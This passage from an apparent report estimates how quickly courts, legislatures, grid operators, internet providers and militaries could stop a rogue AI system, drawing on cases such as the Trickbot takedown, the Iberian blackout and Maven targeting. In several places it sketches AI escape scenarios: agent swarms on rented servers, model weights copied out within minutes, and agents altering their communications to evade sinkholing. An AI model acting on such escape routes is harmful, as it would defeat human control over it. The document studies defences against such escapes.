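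People may not understand a hastily passed law well enough to apply it correctly. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed 44 prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act and found that the charges were wrong in every one.

Governments often took the most urgent step before passing a new law. Roosevelt closed US banks on 6 March 1933, three days before Congress met, using a doubtful reading of a law from the First World War. The British government based its first coronavirus lockdown on a public health law from 1984. Officials trying to stop an AI system would probably also look for a power they already had, as the US Commerce Department did with its export-control letter to Anthropic.

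A prepared bill would save some time if existing powers turned out to be too weak. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is before Congress, could serve as a draft, but legislators would still have to agree to pass it. Everyone could see the bank queues in 1933 and the full hospitals in 2020, but an AI system spreading through rented servers would be much less obvious, and companies that depend on it might dispute that there was an emergency.

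### Restraining orders, injunctions and appeals

A single judge can order a halt without waiting for hundreds of lawmakers to agree. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the main emergency orders in US federal courts. Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reproduce the rule in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*.

A temporary restraining order briefly keeps things as they are. A judge may issue one without notifying the other side, but only if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable harm would happen before that side could be heard. The lawyer asking for the order must also explain in writing any efforts to give notice and why the judge shouldn't require it. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it for the same period, or for longer if the other side consents. The other side can ask the judge to cancel it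 on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows.

A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case. The judge can issue one only after the other side has been notified, and usually reads written arguments and holds a hearing first. Rule 65 sets no deadline for the decision. If the judge has already issued a restraining order without notice, the hearing on the injunction takes priority over nearly all other court business.

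The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but usually not a temporary restraining order. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the injunction, so a company ordered to shut down its AI system would have to obey during the appeal unless it requested and won a stay, which is an order that puts the injunction on hold. A judge who expects an appeal can grant a short stay in advance.

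### The Trickbot takedown

A botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, is one of the closest precedents for a swarm of AI agents on other people's machines. The Trickbot botnet had infected more than a million computers and spread ransomware (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*). According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft filed a complaint against Trickbot's unknown operators on 6 October 2020, and a federal judge in Virginia granted the company a court order the same day.

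Microsoft argued in court that Trickbot damaged its brand by corrupting Windows while still displaying Microsoft's trademarks. The order targeted the servers that sent instructions to the infected computers, so Microsoft didn't have to clean a million machines. By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had eliminated 94% of what the company called Trickbot's critical infrastructure, according to Duo. Microsoft continued to have new servers taken down as the operators added them.

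The same-day order was one step in a much longer response. Trickbot had been active since 2016, and Microsoft spent months identifying its servers before going to court. The Aisuru botnet emerged in late 2024, and the authorities didn't disrupt it until March 2026, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Duo also notes that such takedowns often have only a temporary effect, because the criminals can get new servers and rebuild.

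### Anthropic's case against the defence department

The Trickbot operators did not contest the case in court. When both sides argue a case, even an urgent ruling takes longer. In February 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

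According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked for emergency relief the same day. Judge Rita Lin held a first conference the next day and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the filing. She suspended it for seven days so that the government could seek a stay from a higher court. The restrictions had been in place for 34 days by the time the injunction could take effect.

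Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic again in her final judgment on 27 August. But on 25 September, nearly seven months after the department's designation, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in a parallel case, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

Here a company used the courts to stop a government. A company could also use them to fight an order to shut down its AI system, and a quick injunction could let the company turn the system back on before anyone had determined whether it was safe.

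### The deportation flights of March 2025

On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg issued two orders to stop the US government from deporting Venezuelan migrants. The government obeyed the first within hours, but whether it disobeyed the second is still in dispute. Boasberg's opinion in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) gives the times.

Five detained migrants sued at 1:12 a.m. because they expected the government to deport them under a wartime law from 1798. The judge learned of the case at about 8:00. At 9:40, without waiting to hear from the government's lawyers, the judge ordered the government not to deport the five. Officials passed the order on quickly, and several of the five said guards had taken them off planes.

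At 10:15 the migrants' lawyers asked for an order covering everyone in the same position. The government asked the judge to wait until Monday. He set a hearing for 5 p.m. and adjourned it at 5:22 so that the government's lawyer could find out whether any flights were leaving. Two planes took off during the break, at about 5:25 and 5:45. When the hearing resumed, the lawyer said he had no flight details he could share.

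At about 6:45 the judge told the lawyer that anyone covered by the order had to be returned, even if their plane was already in the air. A written order followed at 7:25. The planes landed in Honduras at 7:37 and 8:10, stayed there for several hours, and then flew on to El Salvador, where most of the passengers were put in prison. The government had more than five hours after the spoken order to turn the planes around.

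The government's lawyers later argued that a judge's spoken instruction isn't binding as an injunction, and that the written order didn't mention returning the planes, Good Morning America reports. They also argued that passengers who had left US airspace had already been removed. The Supreme Court cancelled the order on 7 April because the migrants had sued in the wrong place. Judge Boasberg then found probable cause for criminal contempt, which means deliberately disobeying a court. One appeals judge thought the order was too unclear for that, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *J.G.G. v. Trump*. The full appeals court heard arguments about the contempt inquiry on 29 September 2026, more than 18 months after the flights (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights*, 2026).

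A judge trying to stop an AI system would know far less than the developer about where it was running, and the developer might be slow to say. The judge would also have to write a precise order in a hurry. An order to "shut down" a model might not clearly cover a copy on a partner's servers, or agents that had already started work with a different model.

### Who can carry out a court order

Under Rule 65, an injunction binds only the parties to the case, their staff, agents and lawyers, and others actively working with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. "Agents" here means people or firms that act for a party, not AI agents. A judge can fine or jail people who disobey, but has no more control over an escaped AI agent than a regulator does.

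The judge therefore has to find someone who controls the system. As with an agency's order, this is harder if copies are running on other companies' servers, because each company needs to know about the order and which accounts to close. Foreign companies may need an order from a court in their own country. If an operator refuses to comply with a judgment, Federal Rule 70 lets the judge appoint someone else to carry it out at the operator's expense, but this helps only if that person has the necessary passwords and skills.

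The Sality botnet had no central server to seize, because infected computers passed commands directly to one another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the authorities seized internet domains linked to the botnet while a team from CrowdStrike ran a "sinkhole" operation, diverting infected computers' traffic to machines that defenders controlled. The legal power would have achieved little without engineers who knew how the botnet worked. A swarm of AI agents without a central server would probably be harder to stop, since the agents could change how they communicate once they noticed the diversion.

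### Fastest time, usual time and longest step

The fastest law was the Emergency Banking Act, which the president signed less than nine hours after Congress opened. Ordinary laws usually take between several months and two years. Agreeing on a law normally takes longer than putting it into effect, but the AI Act took 39 months to enter into force, and its high-risk rules will apply slightly more than 39 months after that.

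The fastest court order with an exact time came 8 hours and 28 minutes after the migrants filed their case, and for most of that time no judge had seen it. The court's second order in that case was never fully carried out. Microsoft also got its order against Trickbot on the day it filed, but the investigation before filing was the longest step. A contested injunction is more likely to take weeks, as Anthropic's did, where the longest step was the judge's decision.

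## Switching off electricity and networks

Regulators and judges depend on the AI system's operator to carry out their orders, but a power company can cut off a data center without its owner's help, and network providers can cut its connections. Grid equipment disconnects a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second, but people take much longer to choose the right switch. A data center can also run for a day or more without the grid.

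### Four ways to disconnect customers

The fastest disconnections happen without anyone's approval. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six faults on one high-voltage line in July 2024. Relays and breakers cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds.

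Automatic load shedding takes somewhat longer, usually about a second. When demand exceeds supply, a grid's generators slow down and its frequency falls below the normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe). At set frequencies, relays disconnect blocks of customers that engineers chose in advance. The relays respond only to frequency, so they can't single out a building based on what its computers are doing.

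Grid operators can also order power companies to disconnect customers. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, enters its highest emergency level if reserves fall below 1,500 megawatts or the frequency falls below 59.8 hertz, according to its *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026). Under its operating rules, companies have 30 minutes to complete an ordered cut if they can open the breakers by remote control, and an hour if they can't (ERCOT, 2025).

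Planned disconnection is the slowest and least disruptive method. Some large customers agree to use less power in an emergency for payment or lower prices, but they need notice. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires at least 24 hours' notice for one such service.

| Method | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and circuit breakers | Automatic | 42 to 66 milliseconds in the July 2024 case |
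| Load shedding at low frequency | Automatic | About a second |
| Ordered cut, remote control | Grid operator | Up to 30 minutes in Texas |
| Ordered cut, other methods | Grid operator | Up to an hour in Texas |
| Paid reduction | Agreed in advance | At least 24 hours' notice in Texas |

### An ordered power cut in New Orleans

On 25 May 2025, several power plants and a major transmission line in Louisiana were out of service. At 4:00 p.m., MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, found that losing one more line could start a chain of failures (MISO, *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event*, 2025). About twenty minutes later, MISO phoned the power company Entergy and ordered it to cut 500 megawatts "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas".

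According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), staff then called MISO back to ask whether rerouting power would be enough, as the two had previously agreed, and learned that it wouldn't. They also found that another company controlled the supply in Slidell. At 4:33 they began cutting local circuits, starting with those least important to public safety. By 4:39 they had cut only 75 megawatts, so they opened breakers on larger lines instead. The danger passed at 4:53, and the last customers got their power back at 10:41 p.m.

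The order therefore took 33 minutes to carry out, although each breaker needed only a fraction of a second. Entergy blames the vague order, which named an area instead of particular substations. Entergy has an interest in blaming MISO, but 13 minutes did pass between the order and the first cut. The people involved practise power cuts twice a year, so staff with no plan for cutting off an AI system would probably take longer.

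### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within half a minute, in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up the official investigation and summarized it in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The investigators found no single cause. The voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and their loss raised the voltage further.

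| Local time in Spain | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts near Granada disconnect |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Generators supplying about 1,650 more megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |
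| 12:43 | The first Spanish substation gets power back, from France |
| 00:22 the next day | Portugal's supply is back |
| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
| 07:00 | Spain is meeting 99.95% of demand |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first event in the table to the last disconnection. Restoring power to all of Spain's transmission substations took about 15 and a half hours, roughly 2,000 times as long. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) is the source for the last seconds of the collapse, and *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (Meyer-Tien) is the source for the Portuguese restoration time. The Spanish restoration times are from the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

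Automatic load shedding worked in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. It is designed for when there is too little generation, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high. Spain's operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand. About 58% of it was connected when the collapse began, and there was no time to connect the rest.

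Restoration is slow because most power plants need electricity to start. Spain first used power from France and Morocco, and then plants that can start without outside electricity. Portugal began with two such plants. Operators also have to reconnect generators and customers in matching amounts, or the restored part of the grid may fail again.

The blackout may have caused at least eight deaths, including some from candle fires and generator fumes. A government that deliberately blacked out a region to stop an AI system would risk similar harm and could not quickly undo the blackout.

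### Why a data center keeps running without the grid

When the grid supply fails, batteries in a data center take over immediately. NERC explains that they only have to last until backup generators start, so they usually hold just minutes' worth of energy. Some data centers instead use a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel that keeps a generator turning while its diesel engine starts.

The generators can typically run for 24 to 48 hours, depending on fuel, according to BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025). Fuel deliveries can keep them running indefinitely. Some large AI data centers also have their own gas turbines and may hardly need the grid.

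The Iberian blackout tested these arrangements. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) gives an account from ESpanix, a Spanish company that connects internet providers to one another. All but one of the main data centers stayed up, while smaller ones failed over time. Petrol stations had no power, and fuel trucks were stuck in traffic. Staff at one small data center in Madrid drained fuel from employees' cars for the generator, which had 20 minutes of fuel left when the grid came back.

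Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that within minutes of a blackout in Spain and Portugal, traffic at four large internet exchanges there fell by 33% to 70%, settling at about its usual night-time level. Millions of people had lost their connections, but the core of the network was still working. Hours later, diesel generators began to fail at one large data center, which disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout itself had.

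Cutting a data center's grid supply is therefore too slow for most versions of the hours scenario. In the weeks scenario, the backup generators would run out of fuel if the authorities also stopped deliveries. People inside the building could stop the computers within minutes by shutting off the backup power too, but this depends on getting someone inside who knows what to switch off.

### Virginia's data centers leave the grid

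At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, roughly 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand dropped off the grid in Dominion Energy's territory in Virginia, though no utility had disconnected it. A lightning protection device had failed on a transmission line, and equipment at each end kept reconnecting the line to test whether the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so nearby data centers experienced six sharp voltage drops in 82 seconds.

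Many data centers count such drops. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand. At the third drop, about 16 seconds after the first, data centers drawing about 1,260 megawatts disconnected together and did not return to the grid for hours.

Such events have since grown larger. On 22 July 2026, a line failure in northern Virginia led data centers to cut their demand by about 3,800 megawatts, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states. This was almost 4% of the demand on its system. Voltage and frequency jumped, and PJM reduced generation to match the lower demand. It brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30.

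These events are fairly good evidence that a grid can survive the sudden loss of many data centers, at least up to that size. If a government ordered a larger disconnection, operators would want to reduce demand and generation in steps, which would take longer. The events also show that a drop in demand on the grid is a poor measure of whether a shutdown has worked. In each case, demand fell sharply because the data centers had switched to backup power so that their computers could keep running.

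### The Texas law on large loads

During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas power companies cut off power to millions of homes while nearby industrial sites kept running. Utility Dive quotes an energy company executive who thinks the 2025 law could prevent a repeat.

The law, Senate Bill 6, requires utilities to be able to cut off customers that connect directly to high-voltage lines after 31 December 2025. These customers must have any necessary equipment installed before they get power. Utilities can cut them off when ERCOT orders cuts to ordinary customers, but must coordinate with them as far as feasible. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

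A second provision covers large sites, normally those above 75 megawatts, with backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may direct utilities to make these customers either run their generators or use less power. A customer can therefore comply without stopping its computers.

The law could help stop an AI system mainly because it puts a remotely controlled switch at each new site. But the emergencies it covers are electricity shortages, so it gives nobody the power to use the switch because an AI system is misbehaving.

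### National internet shutdowns in Egypt and Afghanistan

Internet providers announce routes, which other networks use to find each provider's customers. If a provider withdraws its routes, outsiders can't reach those customers even though the cables are intact. Early on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government had the country's main providers withdraw their routes. The network-monitoring company Renesys watched the providers disappear one after another, most of them within about 20 minutes. Renesys thought the pattern looked like officials phoning the companies in turn. One provider, Noor, stayed online for several more days. The others returned on 2 February, after about five and a half days.

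Afghanistan's shutdown in 2025 took longer to complete. According to Cloudflare's measurements, fixed-line providers had a brief interruption just after 11:30 UTC on 29 September, while mobile networks stayed up. Just after 12:30, all the country's traffic stopped, and it began to return about 47 hours later. The Taliban had been cutting fiber connections in some provinces since mid-September, about two weeks before the nationwide shutdown.

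Both governments controlled a small number of providers. A country with hundreds of independent networks and many international cables would probably need longer, because officials would have to reach more companies and some might refuse.

A shutdown can interrupt the theft of a model. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a five-terabyte model takes 67 minutes and copying a one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes. If officials gave the order the moment copying began, a shutdown as fast as Egypt's would stop the larger transfer but could come too late to stop the smaller one.

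### What keeps running after a national shutdown

Computers keep running without an internet connection. An AI model in a data center can keep using the files and machines it can still reach there. Domestic networks may keep working even when foreign connections are down, and so may satellite links.

Copies in other countries lose only their contact with machines inside the shutdown. Even a global internet shutdown would leave computers running wherever they had power. Agents that depend on a model running elsewhere are more vulnerable. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, cutting the copies off from their shared pool of chips would have stopped them from generating new attacks. They could resume once the connection returned, unless people had removed them first.

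The people trying to stop the AI system also lose their connections. A developer that controls its servers remotely might be unable to send a shutdown command, much as Facebook's engineers couldn't reach their own equipment in 2021. Telephones often fail too. ESpanix had an emergency satellite phone during the Iberian blackout, but Beck Peccoz calls it completely useless because everybody else's phone was offline.

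Disconnecting a single data center from the network avoids most of this damage. It can stop weights from leaving and agents from attacking outside systems, while leaving the machines on for investigators to examine. But responders have to know which data center to disconnect.

### Finding the site, getting authority and protecting other users

A power company knows how much electricity a building uses, but not what its computers are doing. As with an agency's order, somebody has to trace the harm to its source before the power is cut. OpenAI didn't do this until a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. Cloud companies also spread work over several sites, so a customer's programs may restart elsewhere when one site fails.

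Staff in a grid control room can order power cuts without asking a minister, but only to protect the grid. For example, ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorizes its operators to cut off customers when equipment exceeds its safe limits. An AI system that is copying itself doesn't overload power lines, so the operators would need an order from someone else to cut its power, and probably a legal basis for obeying it.

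Protecting other users also takes time. Entergy ranks its local circuits every year by their importance to public safety, and cuts critical customers last. In New Orleans this method was too slow, so staff switched to cutting larger lines, choosing breakers for their effect on the grid. Hospitals have generators and kept running in Spain and Portugal, but patients who depend on medical equipment at home may have no backup.

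A large AI data center with its own high-voltage connection is easier to isolate than a few servers in a city office, because cutting it off doesn't black out the neighbors. But a hospital hundreds of miles away might keep its records there, so officials would have to find out who depends on the site or cut it off without knowing.

### Fastest time, usual time and longest step

The fastest disconnection was automatic and took 42 milliseconds. In Egypt, where people ordered the shutdown, the main internet providers went offline within about 20 minutes, though the time of the order is unknown. The New Orleans power cut, also ordered by people, took 33 minutes from the order, or 53 from when MISO identified the danger.

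Ordered power cuts usually take between half an hour and an hour. A data center then keeps running on backup fuel for a day or two, unless someone shuts it down from inside. For national internet shutdowns, the longest step was the decision, which took more than two days from the start of the protests in Egypt and about two weeks from the first local bans in Afghanistan.

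## Military alert, strike and mobilization times

A government can order a power company at home to cut off a data center, but it has no such authority abroad. If the country hosting the data center won't act, most of the remaining options are military. Armed forces can respond very quickly to some threats because they have chosen the targets and rehearsed the steps in advance.

The table lists military responses from fastest to slowest. The times aren't fully comparable, because some end when a weapon fires and others when troops are ready to leave their base.

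| Response | Clock starts with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun on a warship | Detection of a missile | Seconds |
| US land-based nuclear missiles | The president's order | About 3 minutes to launch |
| US fighters on alert, 2001 | A call to the military | 15 minutes to takeoff |
| US submarine-based nuclear missiles | The president's order | About 16 minutes until ready to launch |
| First battalion of US paratroopers | Notice to the unit | Ready to leave within 18 hours |
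| Planned US air strikes | The commander's guidance | 72 hours until the flights begin |
| NATO's first tier | Notice to the unit | Ready within 10 days |
| NATO's second tier | Notice to the unit | Ready in 10 to 30 days |
| NATO's third tier | Notice to the unit | Ready in 30 to 180 days |
| Gulf build-up, 1990–91 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 168 days to the first air attack |

### Guns, fighters and air strikes

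The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects many warships against missiles that get past their other defenses. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for a target, track it, fire and check the result on its own. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that engineers designed such weapons for threats that are seconds from impact and too fast for people to react to. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers its last mile in little more than five seconds, so nobody has time to approve the shot.

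Fighters on alert need a few minutes to take off, but their pilots also need a target and permission to shoot. On 11 September 2001, civilian controllers phoned the military about the first hijacking at 8:38 a.m. The order to take off came at 8:46, and two fighters from Cape Cod were in the air at 8:53, after the hijacked plane had hit the World Trade Center. With no other target, the fighters waited off Long Island. The vice president authorized the military to shoot down hijacked airliners shortly after 10:10, more than an hour and a half after the first call and several minutes after the last of the four planes crashed.

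Planned air strikes take much longer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle in which US staff prepare each day of flights. Commanders first set objectives, which takes about 12 hours. Staff then spend 24 hours choosing and ranking targets and 30 hours matching them with weapons and aircraft, with some overlap between the two steps. Writing the detailed order, which specifies routes, radio frequencies and refueling times, takes another six hours. The aircrews' units receive it 12 hours before the flights begin.

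Pilots can attack a few urgent targets outside this cycle. Adding dozens of targets is much harder, because moving one aircraft can disrupt the refueling and escort plans of many others. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American commander, General Tommy Franks, was frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen existing targets that had suddenly become priorities.

A single data center could probably count as an urgent target, but attacking it would still take time unless armed aircraft were already nearby. The American bombers that attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 flew about 18 hours from Missouri to reach them. A cruise missile flying at 550 miles an hour takes almost two hours to travel 1,000 miles.

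### Paratroopers, NATO's tiers and the Gulf build-up

The US Immediate Response Force is built around a brigade of 3,000 to 5,000 paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne Division in North Carolina. One battalion must be ready to leave within 18 hours of notice, and the rest follow in the next few hours, according to The Aviationist (2026). In one exercise, more than 600 paratroopers jumped over Texas less than 24 hours after an alert (Army Times' *82nd Airborne soldiers sharpen skills for global response force mission*, 2016). In another, landing about 750 paratroopers in Louisiana took up to 100 hours (U.S. Army, 2016).

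The force's first emergency deployment came after a crowd stormed the US embassy compound in Baghdad on 31 December 2019. *Emergency Paratrooper Deployment Is First for New Army Response Force* (2020) reports that the defence secretary announced the order to send a battalion that night. FOX 29's *On short notice, US fast-response force departs for Mideast* reports that about 700 soldiers left within days and that the division expected the total to reach 3,500 a few days later.

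The 18 hours don't include the time politicians take to decide. The United States had been at war with Iran for more than three weeks when newspapers reported on 24 March 2026 that officials were considering sending the force to the Middle East.

NATO sorts the forces its members have promised into three tiers of readiness (NATO, 2025). The German armed forces' *NATO Allied Reaction Force* lists about 100,000 troops within ten days, 200,000 more within 30 days and 500,000 more within six months. By these deadlines the troops must be ready to move, not already at the front. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls the timetable extremely ambitious. It thought Russia could overrun the Baltic states within a week, before NATO's earlier reaction forces could intervene. Smaller units can sometimes move faster. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD* reports that a British brigade got to Estonia for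 an exercise in 48 hours, which is comparatively rare for the British forces.

The build-up before the 1991 Gulf War shows how much longer a large force takes to deploy. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and American fighters and the first paratroopers reached Saudi Arabia within about a week. These forces were too lightly armed to stop a major Iraqi attack. The air campaign began on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion, and the ground offensive on 24 February, after 206 days. By then the United States had more than half a million troops in the region. Some of the delay was deliberate. In November President George H. W. Bush decided to roughly double the force, and the United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January to withdraw.

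A country can call up reservists quickly if it has prepared. Israel called up about 300,000 within 48 hours of announcing its mobilization in October 2023, although it waited until 27 October to begin its main ground offensive in Gaza. Russia took 37 days to call up the same number in 2022, and most of them were still in training when the call-up ended. Full mobilization, which also turns factories over to war production, takes months or years.

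### How a president could order a nuclear launch within minutes

A nuclear missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. These flight times are about 150 to 300 times shorter than the normal US air-strike cycle, but the US procedure for responding to a nuclear attack still includes a human decision.

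Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the steps for detecting and confirming a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost immediately. Ground stations pass the data to three command centers, where warning teams judge whether the missiles are heading for North America and how confident they are. Radars can confirm the attack about ten minutes after an intercontinental launch. Because radars and satellites work on different physical principles, the same fault is less likely to cause a false warning from both.

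Meanwhile an officer at the Pentagon brings senior officials into an emergency conference, and the president joins within minutes if the attack looks large and real. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase with prepared attack options. The president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement. If the president chooses an option, officers can check a code from the president's identity card and send an encrypted order of about 150 characters within a minute. Land-based missile crews can fire two minutes later, while submarine crews need about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

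The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles. A 1975 study quoted by the National Security Archive (2019) found that land-based missiles would need about seven minutes from the president's decision to reach high altitude. Ronald Reagan later wrote of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

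The US president has to decide quickly only if the land-based missiles are to be fired before incoming warheads destroy them. Most submarines would survive an attack, so the president could wait and retaliate later. Waiting also protects against false warnings, which the United States has had several times.

The short decision depends on years of preparation. Each president issues new guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve or keeps the existing guidance. Military planners turn it into lists of targets, choose a weapon for each and have lawyers review the plans. They also keep the plans current, for example by removing a Russian missile silo that no longer exists. About 250 separate systems support the president's decision, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Staff also get constant practice. According to an older account in Air & Space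 Forces Magazine, they routinely evaluated foreign missile launches, and the Pentagon opened a conference each time.

Planners can also devise a new option during a crisis. According to Knight-Boyle, they can do this fairly quickly if the option uses only a few weapons, but not if it is a large attack with new objectives, partly because lawyers still have to review it. Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, had his staff practise with scenarios that were not in their guidance, to get them used to surprise.

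The nuclear procedure is good evidence that people can make a grave decision within ten minutes, but only when others have done most of the thinking beforehand. A president facing a rogue AI might instead have to start with an unfamiliar problem and no list of targets.

### Approving each shot or supervising a machine

Military systems divide work between people and machines in two main ways. In the first, software finds a target or recommends an attack, and a person approves each one. Georgia Tech (2026) puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, used in the Gaza war, in this group. In the second, a person switches on an automatic mode and the machine fires at anything that fits its rules, while people watch and can turn it off. The American Patriot and Aegis air defences have had such modes since the 1980s.

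People still decide in the second case, but they do so earlier, when they set the rules and turn the machine on. If the rules are wrong, there may be no time to intervene. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter after the system mistook both for missiles.

Having a person approve every shot becomes impractical when many targets arrive at once. Suppose 100 small drones approach at 100 kilometers an hour and the defenders first see them a kilometer away. The drones arrive in 36 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot could approve three in that time, and would need nearly 17 minutes to approve one shot per drone.

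Cyberattacks can spread in about the time a missile takes to arrive, and they are harder to detect. In 2025, criminals who broke into a computer took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second one, about as long as a missile's flight from Russia. Satellites detect a missile launch at once and defenders know what it looks like, but an intrusion may go unnoticed for days, and the intruder may look like an employee logging in.

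Older air defences follow rules written by engineers and work against a narrow range of targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that newer AI models learn from training data, so nobody can reliably predict what they will do in unfamiliar conditions. ARI accepts that AI's speed can be valuable to armed forces, but is concerned about proposals to let such models choose targets in cities and ground battles. A long record of automatic guns shooting at missiles is weak evidence that this would be safe.

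### What AI has done to targeting times

The US military's main AI targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It puts data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which unit could attack them. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

The clearest measurement comes from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In December 2020, the corps took 743 minutes to pass a target digitally to a unit that could fire on it. By August 2024, it took less than a minute, according to MeriTalk (2024). These times cover only that step, so they exclude the time a weapon needs to reach the target, and they don't measure whether the target was correct.

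AI has also cut the number of people needed for targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The U.S. Air Force says that in 2025 tests, software recommended courses of action in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the air force compares tens of seconds for AI with minutes or tens of minutes for people. It rates the software's accuracy as similar to that of people, although The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that some outputs were false. The UK Government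 says its ASGARD system has cut the time to see, decide and strike from hours to minutes.

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. After an attack, Maven could assess the damage and list new targets within minutes.

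These figures measure how many targets US forces hit, not how long each took from detection to strike. Planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed, so its contribution is partly inferred from the pace of the strikes.

As the other steps get faster, human checking takes up more of the total time. Spending just ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets in a day would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Klare reports concerns that officers will accept the system's recommendations without question. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps hadn't been updated. Officials blamed human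 error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. The missing step was a check for outdated information, so a faster system would not have helped.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the attention to AI obscures the broader question of how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed.

The 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes could also become shorter. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software like the kind parcel companies use could assign aircraft to targets in minutes. With time for people to review the result, this stage might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. No such tool yet covers the whole cycle, and the main obstacle is that much of the data is kept in separate units' spreadsheets and slides.

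### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

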